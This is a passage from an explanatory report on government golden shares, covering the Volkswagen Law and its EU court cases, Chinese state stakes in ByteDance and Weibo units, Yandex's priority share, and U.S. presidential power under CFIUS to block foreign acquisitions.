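| State seats on the board | Two each for the federal government and Lower Saxony while they owned shares | None by statute, but Volkswagen's articles give Lower Saxony two |
| Major shareholder decisions | More than 80 percent of the capital represented, where ordinary law requires 75 | Unchanged |
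| Building or moving a plant | Two-thirds of the supervisory board | Unchanged |

Germany told the court that the cap on each shareholder's votes had been 0.01 percent when the company was founded. Even at 20 percent, the cap meant that an investor with 60 percent of the shares could cast only as many votes as Lower Saxony could with 20 percent.

### How the votes add up

At an ordinary German company, shareholders need more than 25 percent of the capital represented at a meeting to block resolutions such as a merger, a dissolution or a change to the articles, but at Volkswagen they need only 20 percent. Turnout affects the result because Lower Saxony's fifth becomes a larger part of the total when other shareholders stay away.

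| Voting shares represented | Lower Saxony's part of them | Can it block under the ordinary rule? | Can it block at Volkswagen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20 percent | No | Yes |
| 90 percent | 22.2 percent | No | Yes |
| 80 percent | 25 percent | No, by the narrowest margin | Yes |
| 75 percent | 26.7 percent | Yes | Yes |

The special majority therefore matters only when turnout is 80 percent or more. Turnout at Volkswagen is usually that high, because Lower Saxony, Qatar and the Porsche and Piëch families' holding company have together held about 90 percent of the votes in recent years. Any shareholder with 20 percent of the votes could use the rule, but *Free movement of capital and golden shares in Volkswagen*, a 2014 analysis of the law, concludes that the legislature wrote it for Lower Saxony's benefit.

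Volkswagen's supervisory board has 20 members, half of whom represent employees, as is normal for a large German company. In such companies the chairman usually comes from the owners' side and can break a tie. At Volkswagen, Lower Saxony holds two of the owners' ten seats. If its two members vote with labour, the other owners lose by 12 votes to eight, and the chairman's tie-breaking vote does not apply.

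A new or relocated plant needs the approval of two-thirds of the board's 20 members, which means 14 must vote for it and any seven can block it. Labour's ten members can block one without the state, whose two members would need five allies. Lower Saxony's seats therefore matter more for ordinary decisions, where they turn a tie into a majority, than for the plant rule, which politicians usually cite when they defend the law.

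The plant rule also mentions building and moving plants but, unlike U.S. Steel's charter, does not mention closing them. Lawyers could argue that Volkswagen "moves" a plant if it closes one and makes the same cars elsewhere. That argument would be much harder to make if the company let a plant run out of work.

### What the court struck down in 2007

The European Commission sued Germany in 2005 over the voting cap, the 80 percent majority and the state seats on the supervisory board, but did not challenge the plant rule. Germany replied that the law merely recorded a private settlement among people with claims on the company. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument because the parties could no longer change the settlement by themselves once it was in a statute.

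The court then asked whether the rules could deter investors in other member states from buying shares. It considered the cap and the 80 percent majority together. The 80 percent requirement let public authorities obtain a blocking minority with 20 percent of the shares, instead of the just over 25 percent required under ordinary law. The cap stopped any other investor from gaining more votes than the authorities had. The board seats gave the authorities more influence than their shares would normally have given them. The court held that these rules restricted the free movement of capital. It dismissed a separate claim about freedom of establishment because the Commission had offered no specific argument for it.

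Germany's main justification was the protection of workers and small shareholders. The court did not deny that workers deserved protection, but it said Germany had not explained why protecting Volkswagen's workers required governments to have a reinforced position in the company. It also saw that a government might use such a position for public aims that harmed the other shareholders.

### Why the 80 percent rule survived in 2013

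Germany repealed as little of the law as it could. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Überführung der Anteilsrechte* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2008), repealed the cap and the statutory seats but kept the 80 percent majority. The government argued that the court had condemned the combination of the cap and the majority, so repealing the cap was enough. It also noted that a company's articles could still grant board seats within the limits of general company law, which lets shareholders with appointment rights fill up to a third of the owners' seats. Two of ten seats is within that limit, but the four that the old law gave the two governments together would have exceeded it.

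The Commission disagreed and went back to court. It wanted the 80 percent majority requirement removed too, and it complained that Volkswagen's own articles of association repeated the rule (Hamilton, 2013). Courthouse News put the fines at stake at $82 million. On 22 October 2013 the court dismissed the case. According to *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (Cour de justice de l'Union européenne, 2013), the court held that its earlier judgment had condemned the 80 percent majority only in combination with the cap, and that Germany had complied in full. The earlier judgment did not cover the articles, because it had dealt only with the statute.

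The EU's top court decided whether Germany had obeyed the 2007 judgment, not whether an 80 percent majority requirement would be lawful if the Commission challenged only that requirement. AP's *EU Top Court Holds Up State's Say In Volkswagen* overstated the decision by reporting that the court had upheld the law.

### Porsche's failed takeover

The rule was useful to Lower Saxony between the two judgments. Porsche, then a much smaller carmaker than Volkswagen, built up a majority of Volkswagen's voting shares and aimed for 75 percent. At an ordinary German company, 75 percent would have been enough to approve a domination agreement, a contract that lets a parent company direct a subsidiary's management and draw on its cash. Volkswagen's threshold was more than 80 percent, so Porsche needed the state's support.

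Just Auto describes the law as a barrier to Porsche's bid, which collapsed. Volkswagen eventually bought Porsche's car business instead. The bid also failed because Porsche had borrowed heavily to buy the shares and the financial crisis made those debts hard to refinance. Access to Volkswagen's cash might have rescued the plan, but the state's blocking minority stood in the way.

This is the best evidence that the law did what the parties to the 1959 settlement wanted. The law stopped one shareholder from taking complete control and probably protected Volkswagen's small shareholders from paying for Porsche's debts. The families became the dominant owners anyway, and their holding company still has just over half the votes.

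### Who influenced whom in 2015?

The company can also influence the government. In September 2015 U.S. regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Stephan Weil, Lower Saxony's premier and a member of Volkswagen's supervisory board, addressed the state parliament about the scandal the next month. In 2017 the newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported that his office had sent Volkswagen a draft of the speech. An unnamed employee claimed the company had rewritten it to make it milder. Weil accepted that Volkswagen had seen the draft but said it had checked only facts and legal points, since a careless phrase could have harmed the company in American lawsuits. He said his criticism of the company had stayed in.

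Even in Weil's version of events, the company under scrutiny commented in advance on what he would tell the parliament that was supposed to hold him to account. This was hard to avoid because as a board member he had a legal duty to protect the company, including its secrets, while as premier he owed parliament a frank explanation. Either an honest legal check or a favour to Volkswagen could have made the speech more cautious.

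The board seat gave Weil an extra reason to defer to Volkswagen, but the episode does not clearly prove private capture, since any premier would be careful with the state's largest industrial employer. Weil's government was also close to the company's labour leaders. When the court ruled in 2013, the state cabinet met at Volkswagen's headquarters, and The Irish Times' *EU’s top court rules Germany can keep VW veto law* pictured Weil facing the press beside the head of the works council, which represents employees. Lower Saxony could reduce the conflict of interest by sending outside experts to the board, but voters would then find it harder to tell who was responsible for the state's votes there.

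### From the 2024 deal to the 2026 plan

In September 2024 Volkswagen cancelled a job guarantee dating from 1994 and said it might have to close plants in Germany. That December, after strikes, it agreed with the union IG Metall to cut 35,000 jobs at the core brand, mostly through partial retirement and severance payments, with no compulsory redundancies before 2030, as inSüdthüringen's *VW will stärker sparen* reports. Cuts at Audi and Porsche brought the total in Germany to 50,000. Weil had opposed closures in public, but the union negotiated the deal with the support of strikes and ten board votes, so nobody can say how much the state's two votes added.

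The conflict resumed after about eighteen months. Volkswagen stopped making cars in Dresden, which is outside Lower Saxony, in December 2025. In June 2026 a magazine reported that management was considering cutting up to 100,000 jobs worldwide and closing four German plants. Olaf Lies, who had succeeded Weil, said the state would not agree to anything that relied on closures, according to AWP's *Salzgitters Bürgermeister Klingebiel verärgert über VW*.

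Management was also considering moving the core Volkswagen brand and the components business into separate companies. Financial and legal insiders told Reuters that this could be a first step toward getting around the Volkswagen Law, presumably because the law binds the parent company and not its subsidiaries. One insider predicted that Lower Saxony would never vote to reduce its own power.

Managers could also put pressure on the state by turning to shareholders. Finance.ua's *Volkswagen погодив план найбільшої реструктуризації в історії* reported that they considered calling an extraordinary shareholders' meeting to push the plan through against the workers and Lower Saxony. German company law lets shareholders override a refusal by the supervisory board with three-quarters of the votes cast. As worded, the 80 percent rule would not raise this threshold, because it applies to majorities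 of the capital represented rather than of the votes cast. At a turnout of 90 percent, Lower Saxony would have had about 22 percent of the votes, too few to stop the override alone. It is less clear whether shareholders could also override the two-thirds rule on moving plants.

The meeting never took place. The supervisory board approved a restructuring plan on 3 September, while the state government was still warning that day against any attempt to get round the law (*Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung*, 2026). Volkswagen (2026) announced that the vote was unanimous, so the state and labour members supported the plan. Dow Jones Newswires' *Volkswagen-Aufsichtsrat segnet Sanierungspaket ab* (2026) and Industriemagazin's *Wolfsburg zieht die Reißleine beim alten Autoriesen* give the details.

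| Issue | What management was reportedly considering in June | What the board approved in September |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Up to 100,000 cuts, double the earlier plan | Another 50,000 cuts by 2030 |
| Four German plants | Closure | No closure yet, but no promise of new models when current ones end between 2031 and 2034 |
| Core brand and components | Separate companies | Both stay in the parent company |

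If the new cuts come on top of the 50,000 already planned, the total matches the 100,000 reported in June. The state and labour seem to have won little on the number of jobs. Their clearest victory was on the company's structure, and it preserved their own power. The plants got a reprieve, but together they must cut their costs by €1.5 billion a year before Volkswagen will consider, by June 2027, giving them new models. Industriemagazin calls this an ultimatum that will probably end with the plants running empty.

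The dispute resumed within three months. By late November Volkswagen had given notice to end its collective wage agreements, and Lies attacked how it had done so. ecomento's *Lies macht Druck auf Volkswagen-Führung* (2026) reported that he also demanded the company revive a new production line in Wolfsburg that it had stopped to save money. He argued that the line would make German production cheaper and said it "must not die".

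### Protecting a region or delaying change?

One argument in the veto's favour is that its rules are public. Anyone who buys Volkswagen shares can look up the 80 percent majority and the plant rule, whereas a buyer of U.S. Steel's products or plants has to guess what one president will want. The power also belongs to the state rather than to one person, and a change of government would probably not change the policy much. Lies is a Social Democrat, his deputy on the board is a Green, and a motion published by the left-wing party Die Linke called for the state parliament to defend the stake, the blocking minority and the plant rule.

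Unlike the holder of a £1 golden share, Lower Saxony pays part of the cost of its decisions. It has 20 percent of the votes at Volkswagen but only about 12 percent of all the shares, because many of the shares are non-voting. If a surplus plant lost €100 million a year, the state would bear roughly €12 million of the loss and the other owners €88 million. The state therefore has some reason to avoid such losses, but much less than the other owners do.

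Critics can point to Volkswagen's spare capacity and its share price. The company says its European plants could build 500,000 more cars than it needs, and in June its shares were at their lowest in 16 years. Ulrich Hocker, who represents small shareholders, told Reuters that Volkswagen has too much co-determination (employees' say in running the company), which works only while the company is growing. Investors seem to have feared a long fight, since the shares rose 7.9 percent on news of the September deal. The quick return to negotiations after 2024 suggests the first deal had put off some of the necessary cuts.

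That does not prove the state caused the delay. American tariffs and Chinese competition have hurt Volkswagen too, and labour could have blocked the relocation of plants without the state's votes. Those votes probably did strengthen labour's position, because management could not count on a majority of the board. Slower cuts may also be worth some cost if they let workers retire or find other jobs instead of all looking for work at once. Nobody has published an estimate comparing those benefits with the losses to shareholders.

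The veto has not reliably favoured Lower Saxony's plants over others. Of the four plants without a promised successor model, Emden and Hanover are in the state, while Zwickau and Neckarsulm are elsewhere. Lies's demand for investment in Wolfsburg shows how workers' interests can diverge, since a car built there will not be built at another plant. Studies of Brazilian companies found that politicians shifted jobs between regions before elections. Lower Saxony is due to elect a new parliament in the autumn of 2027, a few months after Volkswagen's review of the four plants.

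## Have governments used special shares to control what people read and watch?

In China, three state bodies own a stake in the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the director they nominate can reject the company's choice of editor in chief. Their stake is much smaller than the one Lower Saxony uses to influence where Volkswagen builds its cars. The Russian search company Yandex also had a golden share, but it covered ownership and, later, data. The Kremlin influenced Yandex's news page through media law and private pressure on its managers, and that pressure began before the share existed.

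### A 1 percent stake and a say over the editor

The Chinese state has commonly used golden shares since 2015 to influence private news and content companies, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a report from the Financial Times. Chinese companies and officials call these holdings "special management shares". In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to ask for at least a 1 percent stake, a board seat and the right to review content.

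ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, sold 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary in April 2021. The subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin and for the news aggregator Toutiao, as Yang and Goh (2021) reported. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) used corporate records to identify the three owners of the buyer:

- a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator
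- China Media Group, the national broadcaster
- the investment arm of Beijing's city government

They paid 2 million yuan, or about €275,000. Their director is Wu Shugang, a former head of the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The subsidiary's charter and bylaws, which the Financial Times saw, give Wu a vote on investment plans, mergers, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some issues, but they cannot appoint or dismiss the editor in chief without his approval. He can also chair the content safety committee or choose its chair, and can call a board meeting at any time.

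The Irish Times describes Wu as having the right to appoint the editor, but the clause it quotes only lets him veto candidates. He cannot install his own choice, though he can keep refusing until the company proposes someone he likes. This may be more useful to the state than a veto over individual videos, because a director who attends a board meeting every few months cannot monitor what Douyin publishes, whereas the editor he approved works there every day.

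ByteDance says the Beijing unit owns no part of its global operations, which include TikTok in the United States, and has no input into them. In 2022 it removed "ByteDance" from the unit's name. Two people briefed on the matter said this was an effort to distance Wu from the company's products abroad.

### Why the state buys into a subsidiary

The social media company Weibo describes a similar arrangement in its accounts. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so Weibo, a Cayman Islands company, keeps its main Chinese licences in a separate company called Weimeng. Four employees of Weibo or its parent nominally own 99 percent of Weimeng. Contracts let Weibo vote their shares, buy them out and collect nearly all of Weimeng's profit.

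In April 2020 a company called WangTouTongDa bought the other 1 percent for 10.7 million yuan. Weibo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the buyer can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain content decisions and certain future financings, without specifying which. The buyer did not sign the contracts that bind the employees, so Weibo cannot vote this 1 percent or force its owner to sell.

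A share in a licence-holding subsidiary therefore gives the state leverage over the whole business. Weimeng and a smaller sister company brought in 86 percent of Weibo's revenue in 2025, and Weibo could hardly operate in China without the licences. The stake probably earns very little, since the two companies paid Weibo's main Chinese subsidiary $652 million in service fees that year. The price of the ByteDance stake may have been low for a similar reason. In both cases the special rights are probably worth far more to the state than the dividends.

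Weibo's description of the deal calls the buyer a "third-party minority stake holder" and does not mention the state. The Financial Times report identifies the buyer as the state investment fund that also bought stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba.

### What is documented, and what people infer

The evidence is weaker for other companies. On 4 January 2023 an entity under the CAC's fund acquired 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. Sayari (2026), which sells corporate ownership data, also traces the shareholder to that fund. Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser. A man named Zhou Mo joined the subsidiary's board, and the CAC has a mid-level official of the same name. Inquirer's *China acquires ‘golden shares’ in two Alibaba units* (2023) reported a second stake, acquired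 in the preceding months.

The records show who owns the Alibaba stake, but the account of its purpose comes from the two unnamed people, and the identification of Zhou relies on a matching name. He may not have the same powers as Wu.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, was still discussing a government stake in January 2023. Some later accounts, including Power's *1% ownership stake. 100% veto power. Sayari exposes the CCP’s invisible control*, list it among the companies with golden shares. Hult wrote more cautiously that the government had "reportedly" taken a stake.

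Even at ByteDance and Weibo, the published terms set out the powers of the state's director but not how he has used them. Wu may have rejected several editors or approved every name the company gave him. An editor might also remove a video because the regulator called, which could happen even at a company with no state shareholder.

### Yandex's two golden shares

Yandex's golden share originally had a much narrower purpose. In September 2009, as the company prepared for a possible stock market listing, its Dutch parent sold a "priority share" for €1 to Sberbank, which Russia's central bank controlled. Yandex (2009) explained that Sberbank could stop any investor or group from acquiring more than 25 percent of the company. Sberbank received no board seat and no say in operating decisions. One Yandex director said the company had wanted a state-controlled holder with no conflicts of interest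 in the internet or media.

The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Acquires Priority Share in Yandex* described the share as a way to assure the government that the wrong owner would not gain control of a "strategic asset". By 2019 many members of parliament wanted more than this assurance, and a bill before them would have limited foreign ownership of important websites to 20 percent. That August, a story about a supposed ban on older cars reached the top of Yandex's news page, and leaders of the ruling party responded by backing the bill, according to Meduza's *The right stuff* (2019).

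In November, after more than a year of discussion, Yandex announced a compromise: a new Public Interest Foundation would take over Sberbank's share and have wider powers than Sberbank had. Stanovaya (2019), in *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile*, traced the deal to negotiations with Kremlin officials who worried that foreigners could gain control of the company.

| Share | Power over ownership and deals | Board seats | Power over content |
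|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo's Chinese unit, 2020 | Veto over certain financings | One of three | Veto over certain content decisions |
| ByteDance's Beijing unit, 2021 | A vote on mergers and investment plans | One of three | Approval of the editor in chief; a say over who chairs the content safety committee |
| Yandex under Sberbank, 2009 | Veto over stakes above 25 percent | None | None |
| Yandex under the foundation, agreed in 2019 | Veto over stakes of 10 percent or more, major transfers of intellectual property, changes in the handling of user data, and agreements with foreign governments | Two of 12 | None listed |

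The foundation could replace Yandex's management only in exceptional cases, according to Meduza's *So we aren't shaken* (2019). ITMO University, which has a representative on the foundation's board, says the members cannot influence Yandex's other operations. The board also includes people from other universities and a business association, and originally had three Yandex managers. But the foundation's director was Yelena Shmeleva, who had helped run Vladimir Putin's 2018 election campaign. The Bell's *Putin election campaign chief given role in Yandex management* reported that her appointment immediately raised fears of Kremlin influence.

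In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business. It gave up its own priority share in the deal, but Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex* reported that the foundation would keep its role at the Russian company. Fear of foreign control had been the main public argument for the foundation, so the sale removed much of its original purpose. The foundation could still help the state vet future buyers or protect user data.

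### Who decided what Yandex's news page showed?

The Kremlin tried to influence Yandex's news page before either version of the share existed. Reiter (2022) reports in *Toxic assets* that officials from the presidential administration came to Yandex's office in 2008, soon after Russia's war with Georgia. According to Lev Gershenzon, who then ran the news service, they wanted the homepage to use only sources the Kremlin approved. They also asked for access to the homepage's controls "in the event of war". Yandex's managers talked their way out of complying.

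The officials kept coming back. An employee who helped draw up the eventual list told Reiter that in 2015 they wanted the top stories to come from three to five approved outlets. The two sides settled on 15 of the 50 outlets that other media cited most, including some that ranked outside the top 20 but that the administration liked. Sberbank held the golden share at the time, but the share's terms gave it no power over which outlets supplied the top stories.

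In 2016 Russia's parliament passed a law making news aggregators responsible for the accuracy of stories from any outlet not registered with Roskomnadzor, the media regulator. Aggregators that failed to remove unverified stories promptly faced fines of up to 1 million roubles (about $15,000). Fortune (2016) quoted Yandex as warning that its news service could not continue in its current form under the bill. *How a new law is making it difficult for Russia's news aggregators* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that once the law took effect, Yandex dropped blogs, foreign media and independent outlets such as Meduza, a Russian-language site based in Latvia. Yandex's homepage hardly mentioned the 2017 anti-corruption protests, which drew more than 60,000 people in 82 Russian cities. Yandex denied censorship and blamed a delay that it said the law had caused.

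Former employees say the private list kept the newspaper Novaya Gazeta and the radio station Ekho Moskvy out of the top headlines, even though both were registered in Russia and Yandex could legally have shown their stories. Yandex says an algorithm picks the top stories from registered media automatically, but the algorithm could still be choosing from a shorter list of those outlets.

Yandex may also have followed some rules more strictly than the law required. In 2021 it began labelling outlets the state had designated "foreign agents", and said the law required this. A lawyer quoted in Meduza's *Yandex news aggregator starts warning Russian readers which sources are 'foreign agents'* (2021) argued that the duty applied only to the outlets themselves. The legal position was clearer for search results. After Russia blocked Novaya Gazeta's new European edition in April 2022, Yandex removed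 links to it and cited the law on information, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022).

The best argument that the golden share mattered comes from the first months of the full-scale war in Ukraine, when many Yandex employees wanted to take the news off the homepage. A senior manager told Reiter that if Yandex closed the news service, its deputy chief executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan, would be "kicked out" and the leadership would change. The foundation could have used its emergency power to do that. But the manager called this fear "creeping nationalization", and others expected prosecutors and mass inspections, all of which the Russian state could have used without a golden share.

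Yandex instead agreed in 2022 to sell its homepage and news service to VK, a state-controlled rival, in exchange for VK's food delivery business, VOA reported. VK's chief executive was the son of the Kremlin official who, according to Reiter's sources, oversaw the news on Yandex. The transfer to VK would have added less to the Kremlin's control over the news if the foundation had already made that control reliable. But Yandex's managers had their own reasons to sell, since the service had damaged the company's reputation and driven employees away.

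### What did the shares add?

Both governments could already give these companies orders, so a platform that censors more after the state buys a share may simply be responding to a stricter regulator. In Russia, the order of events largely rules out the foundation as the cause of censorship on the news page. Officials applied pressure first, the 15-outlet list and the aggregator law followed, and the foundation came last.

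The Chinese shares are harder to judge because their terms do mention content. Their most likely benefit to the government is information. A regulator can demand documents only if it knows what to ask for, while a director hears about a new product or investment before the company goes ahead. Osawa and Oster likewise wrote in *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance by Quietly Taking Stake, China Board Seat* that the deal gave Beijing more insight into how the company works.

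Early warning can also help the company, because ByteDance can ask Wu whether a new feature will cause trouble before spending money on it. The Financial Times report links the shares to a move away from the heavy fines that had frightened foreign investors. A director's private objection could prevent a public punishment later, but outsiders would then have even less evidence of what the state had stopped.

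The shares give the Chinese government only limited deniability. A foreign investor who relied on Weibo's description of the deal might miss the connection to the state, but journalists found the ByteDance stake in public records within four months. The government also has little need to hide its part in censorship at home, since it openly blocks websites.

Companies have cared which state body holds the shares, which suggests that holders have influence and don't all use it the same way. Tencent pushed for a holder from Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the national fund, and executives at the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. They presumably expected a city government to care more about a local employer's success than the internet regulator would.

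Researchers could look for an effect by comparing companies that sold special shares at different times. A state-linked investor took a stake in Weibo's Weimeng unit a year before another did so in the ByteDance unit, so researchers could check whether Weibo began removing more posts on the same subjects during that year. But the pandemic began at about the same time, and the state may have chosen Weibo first because it was already worried about posts there.

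### Could it happen where courts and the press are independent?

A special share might add more to a government's power in a democracy than in China or Russia, because a democratic government usually cannot order a platform to drop a newspaper or replace its editor. The share could give it that power, but only if the terms covered content or the people who control it. Neither Sberbank's veto over large shareholdings nor the U.S. president's veto over steel plants would be enough.

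The company would also have to accept the veto without going to court. Judges in a country with strong protection for free speech would probably strike down a state veto over an editor, but only if somebody brought a case. A media company waiting for permission to merge might accept such a veto, as Nippon Steel accepted the golden share in U.S. Steel. A company whose AI models answer people's questions might accept a similar one.

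For this kind of control to work, journalists would have to miss the story or readers would have to lack a good alternative. Former employees told reporters about the Kremlin's pressure on Yandex, yet the audience of its news service grew from 8.9 million people a day in January 2022 to 14 million in March, after Russia invaded Ukraine. By then Russia was blocking many of the independent outlets readers might have turned to. Readers in other countries could switch to a rival more easily, but only if they knew something was wrong. A veto over appointments is especially hard to notice, because the public sees who became editor but not which candidates the state's director rejected.

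## How free is a U.S. president to block a foreign acquisition?

Nippon Steel accepted the golden share in U.S. Steel because a president had blocked its takeover and only a president could lift the block. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act gives presidents this power to stop foreign acquisitions on national security grounds. Using it involves far more procedure than using any golden share, including deadlines, written analysis and a committee of senior officials, but very little of that procedure binds the president's final decision.

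Congress passed Section 721 in 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild already belonged to a French company, as Abdelhady notes in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*, but American chipmakers and officials fought the sale during a trade war with Japan, and Fujitsu gave up in 1987. Opponents complained that the government had lacked the legal authority to stop the deal. The law therefore grew out of economic rivalry with an ally as well as military concerns, and both came up again when Nippon Steel made its bid.

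### From filing to decision

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines deals for the president. The treasury secretary chairs it, and the other eight voting members include the secretaries of defence, state and commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out the steps of a review.

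Companies send the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) either a short declaration, usually of no more than five pages, or a full notice. Most filings are voluntary, but some deals require one, such as those in which a foreign government gains a substantial interest in an American business that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Companies often file voluntarily because clearance generally protects a deal from a second review, while an unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely. Officials also look for unfiled deals. In 2025 they investigated 90 and formally told the parties to file in nine cases, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*.

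The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has 30 days to respond to a declaration and 45 days to review a notice. The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat from the buyer, and the committee also considers the weaknesses of the American business and the damage that could follow. If a risk remains, or a foreign government would control the business, the committee normally investigates for another 45 days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.

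The committee can clear a risky deal on conditions, usually in a national security agreement. For example, the buyer might promise to keep Americans' data in the United States. Under the U.S. Code, the committee may accept such terms only if it determines that they resolve the security concern, and it must consider whether officials can verify and enforce them.

If the committee can't resolve its concerns, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to announce a decision. Members who disagree with their colleagues' recommendation must justify their alternative in writing.

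These periods add up to at most 120 days for a full notice, but companies often withdraw and refile, which restarts the clock. The clock also stops when the government runs out of funding, as it did for a total of more than 120 days in 2025.

Few deals reach the president. In 2025 the committee received 207 notices, investigated 114 and imposed conditions in 25 cases. Companies abandoned another seven deals because the committee could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. The prospect of a presidential refusal can end a plan without a formal decision, as the phone call about Granite City did.

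### What the president has to find

Before blocking a deal, the president must make two findings. The first is that "credible evidence" leads the president to believe the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security. The second is that, in the president's judgment, other laws, leaving aside a statute on economic emergencies, do not give adequate power to deal with the threat.

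Both findings give the president wide discretion. He need not find that the buyer has done anything wrong or is likely to, only that it "might". The statute says that national security includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, but does not define its limits. It lists factors such as defence production, technological leadership and the buyer's links to a foreign government, and also allows any "other factors" that the president or the committee thinks appropriate. A president could therefore count jobs in a steel town as part of national security if he thought the country would need those workers in a war.

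The statute also bars courts from reviewing the president's findings or the decision to block a deal. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* notes that a 2007 congressional report expected these judgments to be "objective", but nobody can enforce that expectation in court.

After an investigation, the committee must normally send congressional leaders a certified report on the results. This duty does not apply to the most important cases, those the committee sends to the president. Certain members of Congress can ask for a briefing once the case is over.

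The law sets firmer limits on which deals a president can block. Section 721 applies only when a foreign person is involved, so a president can't use it to stop one wholly American company from buying another. Later presidents, too, can reopen a cleared deal only in narrow circumstances, such as when a company gave false information or seriously broke its agreement. But a company whose deal was blocked can try again under the next president, who is free to approve it.

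### Eleven orders in 36 years

The Congressional Research Service counts 11 presidential orders against foreign acquisitions up to August 2026. All 11 had the same formal ground because the statute requires the same findings in every case, so the last column gives the sector or, where possible, the more specific concern.

| Year | President | Business | Buyer | Sector or concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
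| 1990 | George H. W. Bush | MAMCO | CATIC | Aerospace |
| 2012 | Obama | Four wind farms | Ralls | Sites near a naval installation |
| 2016 | Obama | Aixtron | Grand Chip | Semiconductors |
| 2017 | Trump | Lattice | Canyon Bridge | Semiconductors |
| 2018 | Trump | Qualcomm | Broadcom | Semiconductors |
| 2020 | Trump | StayNTouch | Shiji | Software |
| 2020 | Trump | Musical.ly | ByteDance | Digital platform; order not enforced |
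| 2024 | Biden | Land used for cryptocurrency mining | MineOne | Site near a strategic military installation |
| January 2025 | Biden | U.S. Steel | Nippon Steel | Domestic ownership of steelmaking; order not enforced |
| July 2025 | Trump | Jupiter Systems | Suirui | Display equipment used in military and infrastructure systems |
| 2026 | Trump | EMCORE | HieFo | Semiconductors |

Some counts by year differ from this one. CFIUS assigns each decision to the year its review began, which gives two for 2024 and two for 2025.

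Presidential orders against foreign acquisitions have become more frequent. Congressional Research Service (2024) counted eight up to November 2024, and presidents issued three more in less than two years after that. All the buyers except Broadcom and Nippon Steel had Chinese owners or backers.

The Jupiter order shows that a president can undo an acquisition years after it closes. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn in 2020 without notifying CFIUS. The committee asked for a notice in 2024, under Biden, and Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the committee had found that Suirui was linked to a firm that could appoint one of its directors and was on a U.S. list of Chinese military companies. Administrations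 of both parties pursued this concern.

### What the courts can check

Only one binding court decision addresses the limits of Section 721. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects near a U.S. naval installation without seeking clearance first. CFIUS issued an order restricting the projects, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls sued, and a district court dismissed the case.

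On appeal, the D.C. Circuit decided *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014). The government argued that the statute barred the claim. The court disagreed because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to bar constitutional claims about the procedure. Neither the statute's text nor its legislative history covered such claims, as explained by Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

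The court then held that Ralls had owned the projects under state law and that the government had taken them without due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Ralls had not given up that right by failing to ask for clearance. Before a president takes property in this way, the government must at least do the following:

- tell the company about the official action
- give it access to the unclassified evidence behind the decision
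- let it rebut that evidence

Suppose the government cites unclassified evidence that a wind farm overlooks a weapons range. The company could reply that the range closed years ago, and officials would have to receive that reply before the president decided. The president could still block the deal without explaining why the reply had not persuaded him.

The ruling was narrow. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* notes that Ralls had not challenged the president's view that its purchase was a threat, or his decision to prohibit it. The appeals court sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond, and left its remaining claims to the district court, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014). The parties settled in 2015. The decision may also be less useful to a company still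 waiting for permission than to one that has completed its purchase, because the court relied on Ralls' ownership of the projects.

The Jupiter case tested these rights again in 2026. Suirui had not sold Jupiter by the deadline, so the Justice Department brought its first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under Section 721. Suirui replied that CFIUS had given it only a summary of the unclassified evidence. The department argued that the district court could not consider this defence. On 26 May the court ruled that it could, but found that CFIUS had disclosed enough in its letters and that Suirui had been able to respond. It put Jupiter under a court-appointed manager while the case continues. Both sides accepted that no court could review the president's findings.

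Courts can require the government to listen to the companies involved, but they can't judge whether its security reason for blocking a deal was good. Requiring this helps when officials have made a mistake. It does much less against capture, because a president who wanted to help a friendly bidder could follow every required step and then block its rival.

### One bid, two presidents

In December 2023, Nippon Steel announced a bid for U.S. Steel at $55 a share, about 40 percent above the market price. U.S. Steel's shareholders approved it by a large majority in April 2024. The United Steelworkers opposed the bid, as did President Biden, Vice President Harris and Trump during the 2024 election campaign.

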